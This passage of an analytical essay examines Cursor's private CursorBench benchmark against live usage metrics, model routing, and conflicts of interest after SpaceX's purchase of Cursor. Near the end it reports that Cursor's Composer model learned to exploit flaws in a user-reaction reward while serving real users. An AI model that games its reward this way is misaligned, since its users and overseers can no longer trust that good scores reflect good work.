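Cursor has tested at least one change both on an in-house benchmark and in live use. In 2025 it gave agents semantic search, which finds code by meaning instead of exact wording. Offline, the agents' accuracy in answering questions rose by an average of 12.5%. ZenML (2025) reports that in live use, users kept 0.3% more of the agents' code, or 2.6% more in large projects, and made 2.2% fewer dissatisfied follow-up requests. All the measures improved, but the live gains were much smaller than the offline gain. The offline questions were about finding things in code, whereas many live requests probably needed no search.

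*Five Charts Cursor Didn't Explain* (Heloir Yan, 2026) explains a chart from the March post in which CursorBench's ranking of whole models was closer to Cursor's live metrics than the public benchmarks' rankings were. The choice of benchmark could change the order. In the technical report, GPT-5.2 led Claude Opus 4.5 by 8 points on CursorBench but trailed it by more than 5 points on SWE-bench Multilingual.

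Cursor is right to check whether its benchmark agrees with live metrics, and few benchmark makers have enough users to do so. But if Cursor revises CursorBench whenever live results contradict it, the two should agree fairly well on the models it has already tested. It would be stronger evidence if CursorBench predicted the live results for new models. Cursor could test this by publishing the new models' CursorBench ranking before their release and comparing it with the live results afterwards.

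The router tests allow a rough comparison between CursorBench and live use for the summer of 2026. Fable 5, which had set the record on CursorBench, also had the highest user satisfaction of the individual models Cursor compared. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol were some way behind and fairly close to each other.

But the best model depended on the kind of work, which a single CursorBench score can't show. O'Keefe and Volkov report in *How Cursor Router chooses the right model for the task* (August 2026) that Fable did best at debugging and visual work, Sol was especially good at planning and understanding existing code, and Opus had an advantage with databases and performance problems. Some of these differences may be due to chance. The router considers a model for a type of work once Cursor is about 75% confident that the model beats the cheap default, and about one in four models that were no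 better than the default would also pass that test.

CursorBench probably also exaggerates how much the choice of model matters for routine work, because its tasks are deliberately hard. Even the leading model fails about a third of them. Cursor trained a predictor of whether a user would be satisfied with the response to a request. Users reacted positively 96% of the time on the requests it rated easiest and 71% of the time on those it rated hardest. A better model can hardly improve on 96%, so the router sends simple requests to Grok, which is cheap.

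Arena's live Coding Index, which doesn't depend on Cursor, also ranked Fable 5.2 above Opus 5.5. However, Sonnet 5.5 was level with Fable 5.2 on the index's measure of task completion, but 7 points behind it on CursorBench.

### A vendor's own benchmark

Cursor keeps the tasks private, which protects them from leaking but means nobody else can rerun the test. The research group Epoch AI also publishes CursorBench scores, but it copies them from Cursor's page, so they aren't independent confirmation.

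Cursor also ranks its own models on CursorBench, and they have tended to do better there than on other benchmarks. Of the ten models in the technical report, Composer 2 came second on CursorBench and fifth on SWE-bench Multilingual. Its successor, Composer 2.5, came first on CursorBench at default settings but third on several independent coding benchmarks, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

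Composer's CursorBench scores may reflect a real advantage for Cursor's users, because Cursor trained the model inside its own harness on the kinds of jobs they request. But Cursor also tracked CursorBench scores during training, and a developer that does this can keep whatever raises the score, as Meta did with Chatbot Arena. Published A/B results for Composer against its rivals, with margins of error, would help distinguish between these explanations.

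The conflict of interest grew in August 2026, when SpaceX, which develops Grok, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, as Verdict reports. The current table shows no obvious favouritism, since Grok's best entry ranks 22nd. Jain also published the large drop in the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5.

The purchase has affected which models Cursor can test. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it didn't trust SpaceX to respect its terms of service. It proposed to end Cursor's access on 12 November and refused to supply future models. The December table therefore includes GPT-5.6 Sol but no GPT-6 model, and a reader who took it for a complete ranking would badly underestimate OpenAI.

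Cursor's live metrics can also mislead. Cursor trained the router to maximise the same kind of satisfaction signal it later used to judge it, much as OpenAI used thumbs ratings for both purposes. A router can only choose among existing models, so it has less room to exploit the signal than a model in training. Cursor has also trained Composer directly on users' reactions, in cycles of about five hours, and AI Beat (2026) describes how the model learned to exploit flaws in that reward while serving real users.

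### Accepted code and correct code

Between late August and mid-October 2026, developers merged 72.7% of the changes that Cursor's agents formally proposed on GitHub, according to Amplifying. But a developer can merge a change without examining it closely, so a merge is only weak evidence that the code is good.

Satisfied developers can also be wrong about how much the tool helps them. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* describes a 2025 experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, with 16 experienced programmers, who mostly used Cursor. They believed AI had made them 20% faster, but they were 19% slower. The models were far weaker than today's, and a larger follow-up found no significant difference in speed. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about current productivity, but it shows why a company can't measure time saved by asking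 users whether they feel faster.

Cursor's live signals still contain more information about correctness than a search engine's. When code fails, the user often gets an error message within minutes and pastes it into the chat. A RedNote user who treated a fungal plant disease with antibiotics would have received no such message. Code with a hidden security flaw is closer to the RedNote case, because it runs normally and counts as a success under Keep Rate until somebody finds the flaw.
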